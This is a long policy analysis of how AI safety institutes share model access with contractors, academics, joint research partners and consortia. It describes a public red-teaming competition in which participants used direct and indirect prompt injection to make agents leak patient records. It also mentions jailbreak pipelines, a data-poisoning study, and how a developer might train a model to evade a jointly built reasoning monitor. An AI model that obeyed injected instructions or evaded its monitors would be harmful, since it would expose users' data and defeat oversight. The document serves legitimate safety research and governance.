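The pilot test used Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. With advice from the network's other members, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran it on three public benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* says the pilot was meant to compare methods, not to discover anything new about the model's safety. Two laboratories can get different scores from the same model if they word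 the questions differently or mark the answers by different rules. The institutes needed to understand these differences before they could trust each other's results.

The second exercise tested whether two open-weight models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) reports that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it. Canada contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. An international group is well suited to this work because each country can supply native speakers who notice when a translation has changed the meaning of a dangerous request.

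In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, on AI agents that can plan and use tools. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among its subjects. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reported that the EU's AI Office and two other members ran the cybersecurity tests. This time the network tested closed models as well as open ones, but it used tasks from public benchmarks. Because the focus was again on methods, ordinary API access would probably have been enough.

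The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as participants in the third exercise, the most ambitious of the network's three. It doesn't list the United States, whose institute has some of the deepest model access.

Some researchers from outside the institutes took part. For the language tests, Australia drew on experts at Data61, the data science arm of its national science agency. Singapore's institute is part of a university. But most of the listed participants represent governments, and taking part doesn't appear to have given anyone early access to a frontier model. Other academics can repeat much of the work, because the open models and public benchmarks are available to them.

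### Whether closeness to universities costs access

| | Canada | Japan | Singapore | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the institute sits | Federal industry department | IPA, a government agency | Digital Trust Centre at NTU | ETRI, a state research agency |
| Main research arrangement | CIFAR grants and NRC projects | Joint work with national research bodies | The centre's own research and earlier grants | Consortium of 24 members |
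| Who can take part | Canadian academics for Catalyst grants, sometimes with foreign collaborators | Mainly partner bodies and companies | Universities and research institutes, with companies in one scheme | Member companies, universities and institutes |
| Money | C$27 million for CIFAR, from 2024 | Unknown | S$50 million for the whole centre, from 2022 | Unknown |
| Developer access | Research with Cohere; access to OpenAI's protocols unfinished in April 2026 | Memorandum with Anthropic, October 2025; access to unreleased models unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

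Canada fits the idea that institutes close to universities have the least access to share. Its institute supports two dozen academic projects, but Canada's known access to Mythos went to an intelligence agency's cyber centre. Singapore would be the best test because its institute is the only one in the table that is part of a university. However, it is not known what access developers give the institutes in Singapore and South Korea, so neither country can be counted for or against the idea.

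Funding universities evidently doesn't stop developers from trusting an institute. UK AISI runs larger grant programmes for academics than Canada does, and it has had much deeper access to developers' models than any known in Canada. However, UK AISI has kept its grants separate from its testing, so its record doesn't show how developers would react if academics joined the tests.

Size and expertise explain the Canadian case at least as well. UK AISI has a large technical staff with years of practice at attacking safeguards, so developers that give it access get useful reports in return. The Canadian AISI has a smaller budget and commissions much of its research from others, so developers may see less reason to give it an unreleased model. If so, the extra C$50 million could help the institute get more access without loosening its ties to universities, but CIFAR's academics would benefit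 only if the agreement included them.

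## Private contractors who test models for governments

The institutes also buy help from companies and non-profits. These contractors are outsiders, but the government directs their work and can hold them to much the same confidentiality rules as its own staff. An institute should therefore find it easier to give access to an unreleased model to a contractor than to a professor with a grant. British procurement records list at least £18.7 million in contracts signed for UK AISI and its predecessor taskforce between September 2023 and December 2025. The records contain almost no information about which models the contractors used.

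### Why the institutes hire outsiders

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce in June 2023, DSIT employed one researcher who specialised in frontier AI. Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's progress report that October (2023) that persuading leading researchers to join the government had been the hardest challenge, partly because it couldn't match companies' pay. By May 2024 the institute had just over 30 technical researchers, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). They tested models on hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomy, an average of about eight people per subject if they did no other work.

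Some of the expertise is also rare. A good test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen has to include the steps where amateurs usually fail, and the people who know those steps have spent years in laboratories. An institute may need a virologist for two months to write questions, and then not again until the following year.

The government can hire contractors quickly, but only if it avoids a full competition. DSIT opened a contract to all bidders on 13 August 2024, with a deadline a month later (*AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, 2024). It signed with the consultancy Deloitte on 10 February 2025, almost five months after the deadline. For most later contracts, DSIT used a dynamic purchasing system, a list of approved suppliers that a department can invite to bid. It chose one supplier, Smarter Society, 12 days after bids closed (DSIT, 2025). Because test periods are short, UK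 AISI needs its tests ready before a model arrives.

### The first partners

On 7 September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its first partners, including ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. The security firm Trail of Bits would study hacking risks. The Collective Intelligence Project, another non-profit, lent its two co-founders to develop tests of social effects. By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partners, and none was a university.

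"Partner" covered several kinds of relationship. At least three partners, Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty, had contracts, but the taskforce's reports don't state what the contracts were worth. The three were to study how AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields and where current safeguards were weak, according to North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023). Carruthers (2023), in *Announcing Advai's selection for the UK Government's Frontier AI Taskforce*, described Advai as having grown out of Ministry of Defence contracts.

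Faculty, a British AI company, signed its contract on 5 September, six weeks before the government announced it. DSIT's *AI Safety Research Services* describes the work only as linked to "a unique capability Faculty have". DSIT held no competition, saying no one else could supply the service.

Vigilance Security Magazine's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* reported that the findings would feed into roundtable discussions with civil society groups, research experts and leading AI companies. A researcher invited to one might learn a good deal, but would not get the data or the model.

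### What the contractors do

A contractor may design a test, run it on a model, supply participants, or build the software. These jobs need very different levels of access.

Contractors who design tests need the least access to models. Under DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), Deloitte writes questions and marking schemes, finds experts to answer the questions so that UK AISI can compare their answers with a model's, and supplies experts to grade answers. Deloitte could do this work without using an unreleased model, because UK AISI could run the questions itself and send back only the answers. Deloitte's earlier contract, which DSIT announced in July 2024, was for automated chemistry and biology tests. According to DSIT (2024), FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built biology tests for models that can use tools.

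UK AISI also paid companies to help it buy more tests. Smarter Society administered a fund for outside evaluations, intended to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". DSIT hired the consultancy Capgemini as a "Strategic Business Partner" while the institute signed up organisations to develop evaluations (DSIT, 2025). Neither notice lists the people who built the tests, so some of them may have been academics.

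Contractors need a model to run tests on, though a public one may be enough. Rethink Priorities UK, part of a non-profit research group, has one of the two largest contracts. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) covers research and evaluations, and its value doubled from an initial estimate of £2.5 million. Pattern Labs, a security company, did "Cyber Evaluation, Safeguarding Analysis and Advisory work", according to DSIT (2024). Its contract was extended to 25 April 2024 and grew by half. DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024) lists the supplier as Turing Innovations, which appears to be the commercial arm of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

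Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, supplies participants. The contract from DSIT (2025) covers about 20 uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people. UK AISI expected these to average 200 people, each for about four hours. Prolific also recruits for 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects people, most with about 1,000 participants. Some participants must use a model directly, but a developer would have good reason not to give thousands of strangers access to an unreleased one.

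Some contractors work on software. OpenMined partnered with the taskforce to build infrastructure for safety research across governments and research organisations. Faculty's January 2024 contract included a "jailbreaking pipeline", presumably software that automates attacks on safeguards. According to DSIT (2024), the contract also covered spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim), models that handle more than text, and obscuring biological data. A contractor can develop such software on public models and hand it to UK AISI to use on unreleased ones.

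Two contracts concerned risk more broadly. DSIT paid SaferAI, a French organisation, to review how UK AISI assesses risk (DSIT, 2025). RAND Europe, a non-profit research institute, studied the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as energy and water under another contract (DSIT, 2026). A third contract, with Gryphon Scientific, has no description beyond its title, *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (DSIT, 2024).

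| Contractor | Signed or awarded | Value | Work | Use of an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | September 2023 | £487,325 | Safety research for the taskforce | Unknown |
| Faculty | January 2024 | £1,054,475 | Jailbreaks, phishing, biology and multimodal models | Unknown |
| Pattern Labs | January 2024 | £293,151 | Hacking tests and safeguards | Unknown |
| FutureHouse | January 2024 | £235,084 | Biology tests | Not needed to write them |
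| Gryphon Scientific | January 2024 | £267,618 | Analysis and research | Unknown |
| Turing Innovations | March 2024 | £160,750 | Red teaming with human experts | Unknown |
| Deloitte | July 2024 | £400,000 | Chemistry and biology tests | Not needed to write them |
| Faculty | October 2024 | £298,630 | Survey of closed models' safeguards | Unknown |
| Smarter Society | October 2024 | £2,300,000 | Running a fund for evaluations | Not needed |
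| Faculty | December 2024 | Redacted | Redacted | Unknown |
| Capgemini | December 2024 | £1,875,000 | Support in commissioning tests | Not needed |
| Deloitte | February 2025 | £950,000 | Questions, expert answers and grading | Not needed |
| Rethink Priorities UK | July 2025 | £5,000,000 | Research and tests on hacking and autonomy | Unknown |
| Prolific | August 2025 | £5,000,000 | Study participants | Unlikely |
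| SaferAI | October 2025 | £63,543 | Review of risk assessment methods | Not needed |
| RAND Europe | December 2025 | £348,959 | AI risks in infrastructure | Not needed |

The list is probably incomplete. Stotles, which collects procurement notices, has two more notices that look like the institute's, one for £289,800 for biology benchmarking and one for £220,000 for recruiting people for an uplift study.

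### Whether contractors used unreleased models

None of these records confirms that a contractor used an unreleased model. Faculty's work in late 2024 comes closest, because DSIT (2024) asked for a map of the safeguards of "selected closed-source advanced AI systems" and the ways to attack them. But a closed model can be publicly available, and Faculty could have done much of this work with a customer account and published documents.

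DSIT's redacted contract with Faculty, *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), required Faculty to cover its computing costs up to a limit, after which DSIT would pay. This suggests that Faculty probably ran or trained models itself. Those could have been open models, which need a lot of computing power because no developer is hosting them.

Faculty's million-pound contract began on 11 January 2024, four weeks before Google released Gemini Ultra. UK AISI tested that model before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Faculty's work on jailbreaks would have been useful for such a test, so the timing is another hint that the company's staff may have had access to the model. But the institute could have used Faculty's methods without giving its staff access.

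TIME also reported that, in a compromise over privacy in the early tests, the developers agreed not to log what UK AISI did on their servers and not to make individual testers identify themselves. This would have made it hard for a developer to tell a civil servant from a contractor. Developers who wanted to keep contractors out would have had to rely on a promise from UK AISI, and any such promise is probably in the unpublished testing agreements.

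Some of the same organisations have used unreleased models while working directly with developers. ARC Evals had done so before it became a partner of the taskforce, and Pattern Labs tested an early version of o3 for OpenAI's safety report. Expert evaluators may get access more reliably from developers than from governments.

### Terms of the contracts

The British order forms refer suppliers to the government's security policy. Under that policy, people who handle government information normally pass a basic check of their identity, right to work, employment history and unspent criminal convictions. Secret material requires a higher clearance. The forms don't name a clearance level for testing models.

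Subcontractors complicate the vetting. DSIT approved two, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa, for Faculty's survey of safeguards. If the survey had involved a developer's secrets, the developer would have had to trust all three companies as well as UK AISI.

UK AISI owns what Faculty produced under the redacted contract. Faculty has a permanent licence to reuse the work, but it must notify the institute first, and the institute can refuse with reasonable justification. Faculty therefore could not put a test into an academic paper or sell it to a developer without first giving the institute a chance to refuse. The clause is useful, though, because it helps keep the test secret.

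DSIT withheld that contract's task and price as commercially sensitive. It also withheld the start and end dates under section 40 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects personal data, although a contract's start date does not identify anyone.

RAND Europe's contract is the clearest on publication. The order form, which DSIT marked "OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE", required a full version of each output and a redacted one fit for publication. DSIT owns both and makes the final decision on whether and how to publish them. By contrast, DSIT lets its Alignment Project grantees own their results and publish without approval. RAND Europe's infrastructure study involved no model testing, so the need to protect a developer's secrets can't explain the stricter terms. The government was buying advice for its own use and kept the control a customer normally wants.

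### American and European arrangements

The best-documented American cases are CAISI's work with Scale AI and OpenMined, which is done under cooperative research agreements (CRADAs) rather than purchases. Scale designed and ran its chemistry test, two jobs that UK AISI often divides between a contractor and its own staff. Nothing published about that test indicates that Scale used unreleased models. OpenMined has now worked with both the US and UK governments.

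NIST can also buy services through ordinary contracts, but US CAISI has little money for them. UK AISI's contracts with Rethink Priorities UK and Prolific total £10 million, more than US CAISI's annual budget.

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, has a stronger legal position. In summer 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, ranging from analysing risks to building tests and tools. Five of the six lots covered particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; hacking; harmful manipulation; and wider effects on society. The other was for software to test AI agents.

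Winning a lot in a tender does not in itself give a contractor access to a model, but Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand access, through an API or other technical means, and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. British and American contractors depend on a voluntary agreement between their institute and the developer, whereas an expert appointed by the Commission would be backed by a legal power to demand access. The Act's duties mostly apply to models on the EU market, though, so these evaluations would usually come after release.

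### Conflicts of interest

The taskforce wanted neutral evaluators because companies that test their own models are "marking their own homework". But it hired from a small field in which many of the best evaluators also work for developers. Gryphon Scientific signed its UK AISI contract on 23 January 2024. Eight days later, OpenAI published a study of whether GPT-4 helps people plan biological attacks. Gryphon had helped design the study's tasks. Deloitte bought Gryphon's business that spring and won UK AISI's contract for biology tests in July. In October 2025 Deloitte announced that it would give Claude to about 470,000 employees, which made it a major customer of Anthropic, whose models UK AISI tests.

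None of this shows that Gryphon or Deloitte favoured a client. But a contractor who expects future work from a developer may describe a bad result too gently. A contractor could also pass the government's questions to the developer. Suppose a biology test has 100 questions and a model can answer 60 of them. A contractor shows the developer 20 of the questions, including 12 that the model can answer, and the developer trains the model to refuse all 20. The score falls to 48, although the model is just as dangerous on questions the developer hasn't seen.

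Developers also have reason to fear that a firm that learns the design of one company's safeguards through a government contract might later advise a competitor. They may therefore object more to commercial contractors than to academics, whose careers don't depend on selling advice to the industry.

The standard terms behind the British government's order forms require suppliers to avoid conflicts of interest and report any that arise, and DSIT can end a contract over one. UK AISI can also veto the reuse of Faculty's work, which makes it harder to sell a government test to a developer. The taskforce applied DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy to its own appointments, but that policy covered people who joined the government, not a supplier's other clients.

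These protections rely on the contractor disclosing information to DSIT, which doesn't have to make it public. The contract notices don't show which developers the supplier also works for. Publishing a list of those clients with each notice would take little work and reveal nothing about the tests. Some clients might object to being named, but the contractor could then choose between taking the government contract and keeping those clients' names private.

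A contractor's owners, as well as its clients, can give it a conflict of interest. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in June 2025, four months after Scale's agreement with US CAISI. American purchasing rules cover contractors whose other interests could affect their judgement, but they don't normally apply to a CRADA, because it isn't a purchase. EU law is stricter for experts whom the Commission appoints under Article 92, who must be independent of any AI provider. Applied broadly, that test would exclude much of the field. ARC Evals was valuable to the British taskforce because it had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic.

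UK AISI can reduce the problem by running and grading the questions a firm writes, which gives the firm less influence over the result. It can also keep some questions that no contractor has seen and compare scores on the two sets. Deloitte's contract includes both writing and grading, so UK AISI would need to check a sample of the grades itself.

### Whether a university could win a contract

The 2024 chemistry and biology tender did not bar universities from bidding, and it drew only three bids. The contract ran for 12 months with a possible six-month extension, long enough to employ a postdoctoral researcher. DSIT expected about 9 per cent of the work, roughly £85,000, to go to subcontractors for laboratory studies, which a university department could have done.

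The competition for the Rethink Priorities contract was harder. DSIT received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations, and gave 70 per cent of the marks for quality and 20 per cent for price. That weighting should suit a strong research group, but a university would first have to register as a supplier, and it would need people available at short notice. RAND Europe had to answer queries within two working days, send weekly updates and finish in six months. An academic who teaches during term would struggle to meet those terms unless the university had full-time project staff.

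Restrictions on publishing are a bigger obstacle for universities. It is risky for a doctoral student to build a thesis on results that the government may decide to withhold, and a young academic needs papers to get a permanent job. Deloitte can accept the same terms because it is paid either way. A university could ask for the right to publish its methods while keeping the questions and model details secret, but it would have to negotiate this before signing.

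Of the companies that won testing contracts in the table, Turing Innovations is the closest to an academic institution. Mila in Montréal won £720,000, according to Stotles' *International Resource*, but that contract was for recruiting experts and producing the 2025/2026 International AI Safety Report, not testing models. Individual academics have become involved in other ways. Yarin Gal became the taskforce's research director in 2023 while keeping a post at Oxford. RAND Europe's order form also suggested that an external academic could check the quality of its work, which would let at least one outsider see the findings before publication.

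### Whether the work becomes public research

Contractors' work can reach the public without their names on it. In May 2024 UK AISI published headline results from tests of public models on hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomy. It had run the tests in April, when the contracts with Faculty and Pattern Labs were ending. The two contractors probably contributed, but readers can't tell how much, and the headline results don't give enough detail to repeat the tests.

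More often, the institute keeps the results. TIME reported that UK AISI often withholds its evaluations for security and intellectual property reasons. Contracts can also take a long time to become public. DSIT announced Smarter Society's contract on 9 October 2025, almost a year after awarding it and six months after the work was due to end. That notice came too late to alert researchers who wanted to submit a test to the fund.

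Contractors' work is more likely to become public when the contract requires publication. Mila had to deliver a report that governments intended to publish. In January 2026 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, won a separate £10.5 million contract for a Centre for AI Measurement. According to Find a Tender (2026), its duties include researching how to evaluate highly capable AI systems and sharing knowledge with others in the field. UK AISI could include a similar duty in its own contracts, for example by requiring a contractor to release a test's methods and a few sample questions once the institute has finished using the test.

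## Joint research, visiting researchers and consortia

A university that can't accept a contractor's publishing terms can work with an institute in other ways. Its academics can write papers with the institute's staff, join the staff temporarily, or enter a public testing competition, and the university itself can join a consortium. The best-documented examples come from UK AISI and from NIST, the parent agency of US CAISI. In one example, members of the public attacked unreleased models without knowing which models they were attacking.

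### The persuasion experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well chatbots change people's political opinions. Its ten authors came from UK AISI, Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. They posted the paper in July 2025, and *Science* published it that December.

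Each participant rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, talked for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statements again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation. The average difference was 9.4 points, and more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

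Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. A developer's later training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With that instruction, 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

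The researchers used 19 models, of which 14 were open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. The other five were closed: GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3-beta. All 19 were public by the time the experiments ended, and nothing in the paper suggests that the team had early access to any of them. The academics worked with the models as directly as the government's staff did. Ed Saunders of UK AISI and Hause Lin of MIT hosted the models, and Luke Hewitt of Stanford helped train them.

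Ordinary access limited what the team could do with the closed models. It could train the open models further on about 9,000 persuasive conversations, but not most of the closed ones, so it also used a method that needs only a model's text. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a copy of GPT-4o to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the predictor chose the best. This added 2.3 points to the open models' effect but only about 0.6 to the closed models'. The researchers suggest that the closed models' replies may vary less, leaving the predictor less to choose from.

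The team also couldn't explain why the newer GPT-4o was so much more persuasive, because only OpenAI knew what it had changed. UK AISI reportedly had an agreement with OpenAI from June 2024, yet the paper describes the developers' training methods as opaque. Either the institute didn't know what had changed, or its staff couldn't disclose it in a paper with outside authors.

The academics did gain technically skilled colleagues and time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that the University of Bristol runs with government funding. Other researchers can build on the study because its code and replication materials are public. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes two further survey experiments with seven newer models.

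In a second joint project, in 2025, UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. UK AISI calls it the largest study of its kind to date. The researchers trained their own models from scratch, so this project also did not require a developer to share an unreleased model with outsiders.

### Academics who join the staff

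Kobi Hackenburg and Christopher Summerfield, who co-wrote the persuasion study, list both UK AISI and Oxford as affiliations. Yarin Gal, the taskforce's research director, had a similar arrangement. The terms of these posts don't appear to be public, so it is unclear how many academics hold one, whether they may use unreleased models, or what they may tell their university colleagues.

In December 2025 NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* advertised federal jobs at the American centre, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits. The centre wanted software engineers, cyber and biosecurity experts, and scientists with experience of measuring AI systems in real settings. Guest researchers at NIST usually stay on their home institution's payroll.

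Universities can also lend staff to a federal agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, normally for up to two years. The Trade Secrets Act applies to academics on loan as it does to permanent staff. A guest researcher's duty of secrecy is more likely to come from a signed agreement. In either case, the institute can give a developer a firmer assurance of confidentiality than it can for a professor who only co-writes a paper.

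Temporary staff and independent academics would normally differ in these ways, although the details depend on each agreement:

| | Academic on the institute's staff | Academic who stays independent |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of subject | Mostly the institute's | Their own, or agreed with their co-authors |
| Unreleased models | Possible, if the developer's agreement allows temporary staff | Only by special arrangement |
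| Classified results | Possible, with a clearance and a need to know | No |
| Publication | The institute can withhold the work | Their own decision, except for anything they received in confidence |
| Afterwards | The duty of secrecy continues | Few restrictions |

A researcher who works part-time at an institute may have access to a model there that their university laboratory doesn't have. Suppose a professor spends two days a week at UK AISI and discovers there that an unreleased model can recognise a certain kind of test. Back at the university, a doctoral student proposes to spend a year developing that kind of test. The professor can't explain why it's a bad idea, and even steering the student towards another subject might reveal something confidential.

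Such posts can still benefit universities. A professor who returns after two years knows how real tests work and can teach students to design better ones. But an academic who wants to go back to the institute, or keep a joint post there, has a reason to avoid criticising it.

### The agent attack competition

A competition can admit thousands of people without vetting them, because the organiser controls what they see. Gray Swan, an American AI security company, invited the public to attack AI agents on its website from 8 March to 6 April 2025. UK AISI sponsored the event with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The American institute joined as a co-judge on 2 April, according to Gray Swan (2025).

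Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 participants, competing for $171,800 in prizes, made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent a job, simulated tools and a set of rules. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants tried to make it reveal another patient's details. They could attack directly, by chatting with the agent, or indirectly, by hiding instructions in something the agent would read, such as an email or a web page.

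About 62,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly one in 29. Participants succeeded in 12.7 per cent of sessions, each of which could include many attempts. The session rate was 27.1 per cent for indirect attacks and 5.7 per cent for direct ones. Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant, but participants succeeded repeatedly against every model.

Automated judges assessed the attempts first. A participant who disagreed could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at UK AISI. The automated judges made some odd mistakes, such as crediting a participant who had made the agent repeat "week-end" 100 times in a scenario where it was not supposed to write French.

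The models came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral. Most were already public, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, but Zou and colleagues say that several, which they don't name, were "pre-release models at the time of the challenge". One was almost certainly OpenAI's o3, which entered the challenge late and became public on 16 April, ten days after the challenge ended.

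Outside researchers used unreleased models in a project that an institute sponsored, but their access was limited. Gray Swan's platform passed their messages to the models and hid the models' names. Participants couldn't switch off a filter or read token probabilities, so they had less access than the lowest level that Charnock and colleagues proposed. A participant who found an interesting failure couldn't tell which company's model had failed or study the cause.

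The access also probably didn't come through an institute. The developers sponsored the competition and had models in it, while the institutes mainly judged. Most likely, each developer connected its own unreleased model to Gray Swan's platform. Hiding the names then protected the developers without asking 2,000 people to sign confidentiality agreements.

Afterwards the team selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 public models. With a single attempt, the attacks worked in 20 to 60 per cent of the scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten attempts they worked in nearly all of them for most models. Testing attacks made for one model on others cost about $1,000, which a university department could afford. The attacks themselves are harder to obtain, because the team planned a private leaderboard to stop developers from training on them and criminals from using them.

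Gray Swan also promised the ten competitors with the most successful attacks fast-tracked job interviews with the company and UK AISI.

UK AISI and several developers sponsored a later competition on indirect attacks. According to NIST, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) lists the models, which include members of the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families and Chinese models such as Kimi K2. US CAISI helped analyse the data. Gray Swan held the competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

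### UK AISI's research agreement with Google DeepMind

On 11 December 2025, Google DeepMind and UK AISI announced a memorandum on joint research. The British government's wider memorandum with the company has the same date. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote for the company that it would share "our proprietary models, data and ideas". The two sides would also publish joint reports, do more research together and hold technical discussions.

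UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* is shorter and mentions shared data and ideas but not models. The omission may not be significant, since the institute had been testing the company's models for two years. But a Gemini model that anyone can pay to use is still proprietary, so Google DeepMind could keep its promise to share proprietary models by giving the institute's researchers generous access to released ones.

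Google DeepMind described three subjects for the joint research:

- **Monitoring a model's reasoning.** The researchers will look for ways to check a model's chain of thought as it works.
- **Social and emotional effects.** A model can follow its instructions correctly and still harm the person using it, for example by encouraging them to depend on it.
- **Economic effects.** The researchers will simulate real work tasks and have experts score them, to help predict how AI will change the labour market.

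UK AISI named only the first and third as initial subjects. Privileged access would help the first most, because outside researchers often can't see a closed model's raw chain of thought.

Neither announcement mentions universities, so nothing public gives a university partner access under the agreement. The two organisations could still invite a professor to join a project. UK AISI and Google DeepMind had already worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and other partners on a 2025 paper about monitoring chains of thought, but that was a position paper and didn't require sharing an unreleased model. An academic would probably need Google DeepMind's consent and a confidentiality agreement to join an experiment on an unreleased model.

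The promise of joint publications is more useful to academics in general, who could learn from experiments they couldn't run themselves. But a joint paper normally needs all its authors to agree to publication, so Google DeepMind could delay an awkward result by refusing. The announcements don't state whether UK AISI could then publish alone.

### Whether joint research weakens testing

UK AISI now tests Google DeepMind's models and also does research with the people who build them. This could make its staff reluctant to criticise colleagues whose data they need for their next paper. The company could also learn too much about the tests. If the two teams develop a monitor for dangerous reasoning together, Google DeepMind will know what the monitor misses and could, perhaps unintentionally, train a model that gets past it.

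Neither announcement discusses these risks. Isaac and Larter mention that Google DeepMind uses other outside testers, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. This partly addresses the risks, because UK AISI isn't the only check on Gemini. But Google DeepMind chooses those testers too, and they also need to stay on good terms with it.

A better argument for joint research is that it can improve the tests. Over months of joint research, UK AISI's staff could learn what to look for in a test that lasts only days, and they could use that knowledge on other companies' models too.

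UK AISI's record with its partners is fairly reassuring so far. The persuasion paper, which its staff co-wrote, reported that more than 30 per cent of GPT-4.5's claims in one experiment were inaccurate. It was published in July 2025, while UK AISI was testing OpenAI's unreleased safeguards. The organisers of the first Gray Swan competition also published embarrassing results about its sponsors' models, and named the models. Zico Kolter, a co-author of the competition paper, sits on OpenAI's board, but the paper still reports how often attacks on OpenAI's models succeeded.

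Those results mostly concerned models that anyone could test, so a developer had little to gain by objecting. UK AISI would need more independence to publish a serious flaw that it found in an unreleased Gemini model through the joint research. The institute could protect that independence by keeping its pre-release testers separate from the joint projects and by using some tests that the company has never seen. A university co-author who doesn't need future access could also help, though the same academic might want access for the next project.

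### The NIST consortium

NIST offers universities a more formal way to take part. In November 2023 it invited organisations to join the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which began work in January 2024. According to NIST, more than 280 organisations joined to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI. Its membership list includes Anthropic, Amazon and Apple, as well as Apollo Research, Baylor College of Medicine and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids.

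Most members of NIST's AI consortium sign a cooperative research agreement (CRADA) with the agency. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, limit membership to organisations, so an academic needs their university to sign. The agreement must name every person who contributes, even informally or for a short time. A professor who wanted a new doctoral student to help would first need NIST to complete an amendment.

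On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a new emphasis on innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI technology. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the change as part of a continuing shift under President Trump. Existing members had to sign an amendment. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August.

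The original consortium had five working groups, including one on red teaming and one on evaluating capabilities. NIST planned six for the new version:

- a group drafting standards for testing AI systems
- a group developing tools to assess AI's risks and effects
- a group looking for gaps in evaluation methods
- a group working with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, on weaknesses of language models used for intelligence analysis
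- a group writing templates for documenting models and data
- a group on chemical and biological security, which NIST restarted from the old consortium.

The wording changed again after President Trump's "super intelligence" order, which *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) dates to September 2026. By October, the consortium's joining page asked applicants for expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology", the science of measuring super intelligence. A university that measures how well ordinary chatbots work could presumably still apply.

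The amended agreement limits what members may say publicly about the consortium to a short fixed text. NIST also asks members to send it drafts of opinion articles and similar pieces for clearance. The guidance doesn't make clear whether this covers research papers that use the consortium's work. A participating professor might need to ask NIST before criticising the consortium in a newspaper, while an academic outside the consortium wouldn't.

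In return, members can help to write standards, meet other specialists and see the full list of the consortium's activities. Nothing NIST has published suggests that they have ever received access to an unreleased model. On its joining page, NIST instead tells members to expect to contribute models, data or products, along with their expertise.

Anthropic belongs to the consortium, but it gave the American institute access to its models under a separate agreement of August 2024, which gave the other members no access. A developer could still provide a model to one of the consortium's working groups, and the public might not hear about it, because NIST gives the complete list of activities only to members.

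US CAISI's separate agreement with OpenMined deals more directly with access. Since March 2026, the two organizations have been studying how to run evaluations when the model, the data or the test has to stay confidential. NIST says the work will use OpenMined's software, including PySyft, which lets a researcher send an analysis to someone else's server and receive only the results the owner approves. An academic could in principle test a closed model this way without holding a copy. So far the work is a research project on methods, and NIST hasn't offered outside researchers a model to try them on.

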